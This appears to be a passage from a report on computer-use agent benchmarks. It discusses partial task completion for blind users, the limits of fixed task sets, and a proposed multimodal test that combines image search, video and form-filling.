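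GPT-5 partly completed another 431 commands, finishing 68.3% of the necessary steps on average. OSWorld 2.0 would give partial credit for this progress, but a partial score doesn't measure whether the progress helps a blind user. That depends on where the agent stops, since a half-finished change in an unfamiliar window may be harder to deal with than no change at all.

The success rates cover only what the participants chose to try. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped giving the agent certain kinds of work after it failed. These choices affect how useful an agent is, but a fixed set of tasks can't measure them. Participants also wanted help understanding unfamiliar screens, recovering from errors and learning to use programs, which a test of whether tasks were finished doesn't score.

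### Combining images, video and page operation

Real research may require an agent to search with an image, watch a video and operate a page in the same task. Dong and colleagues' overview of current computer-use benchmarks describes none that combines all three, but it isn't exhaustive, so one may exist. MM-BrowseComp comes close because its evidence is in images and videos, but it grades an answer rather than a change to a page.

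For example, a user might send a photograph of Northdale's water tower and ask for a place on its next public tour. The agent would have to identify the tower with a reverse image search, find the tour date in the recording of a public meeting, and fill in a booking form. A state checker could then compare the tower, date and name in the finished booking with the correct ones.

If the date were wrong, the result wouldn't show whether the agent had misunderstood the video or misused the date picker. To distinguish these errors, the test could record the agent's date before the agent opens the form. A second version of the task could supply the tower and date, as Video-BrowseComp supplied the right video. Multiplying scores from separate image, video and computer-use tests would not be a good substitute, because those tests differ in difficulty and an agent may lose a detail between steps.
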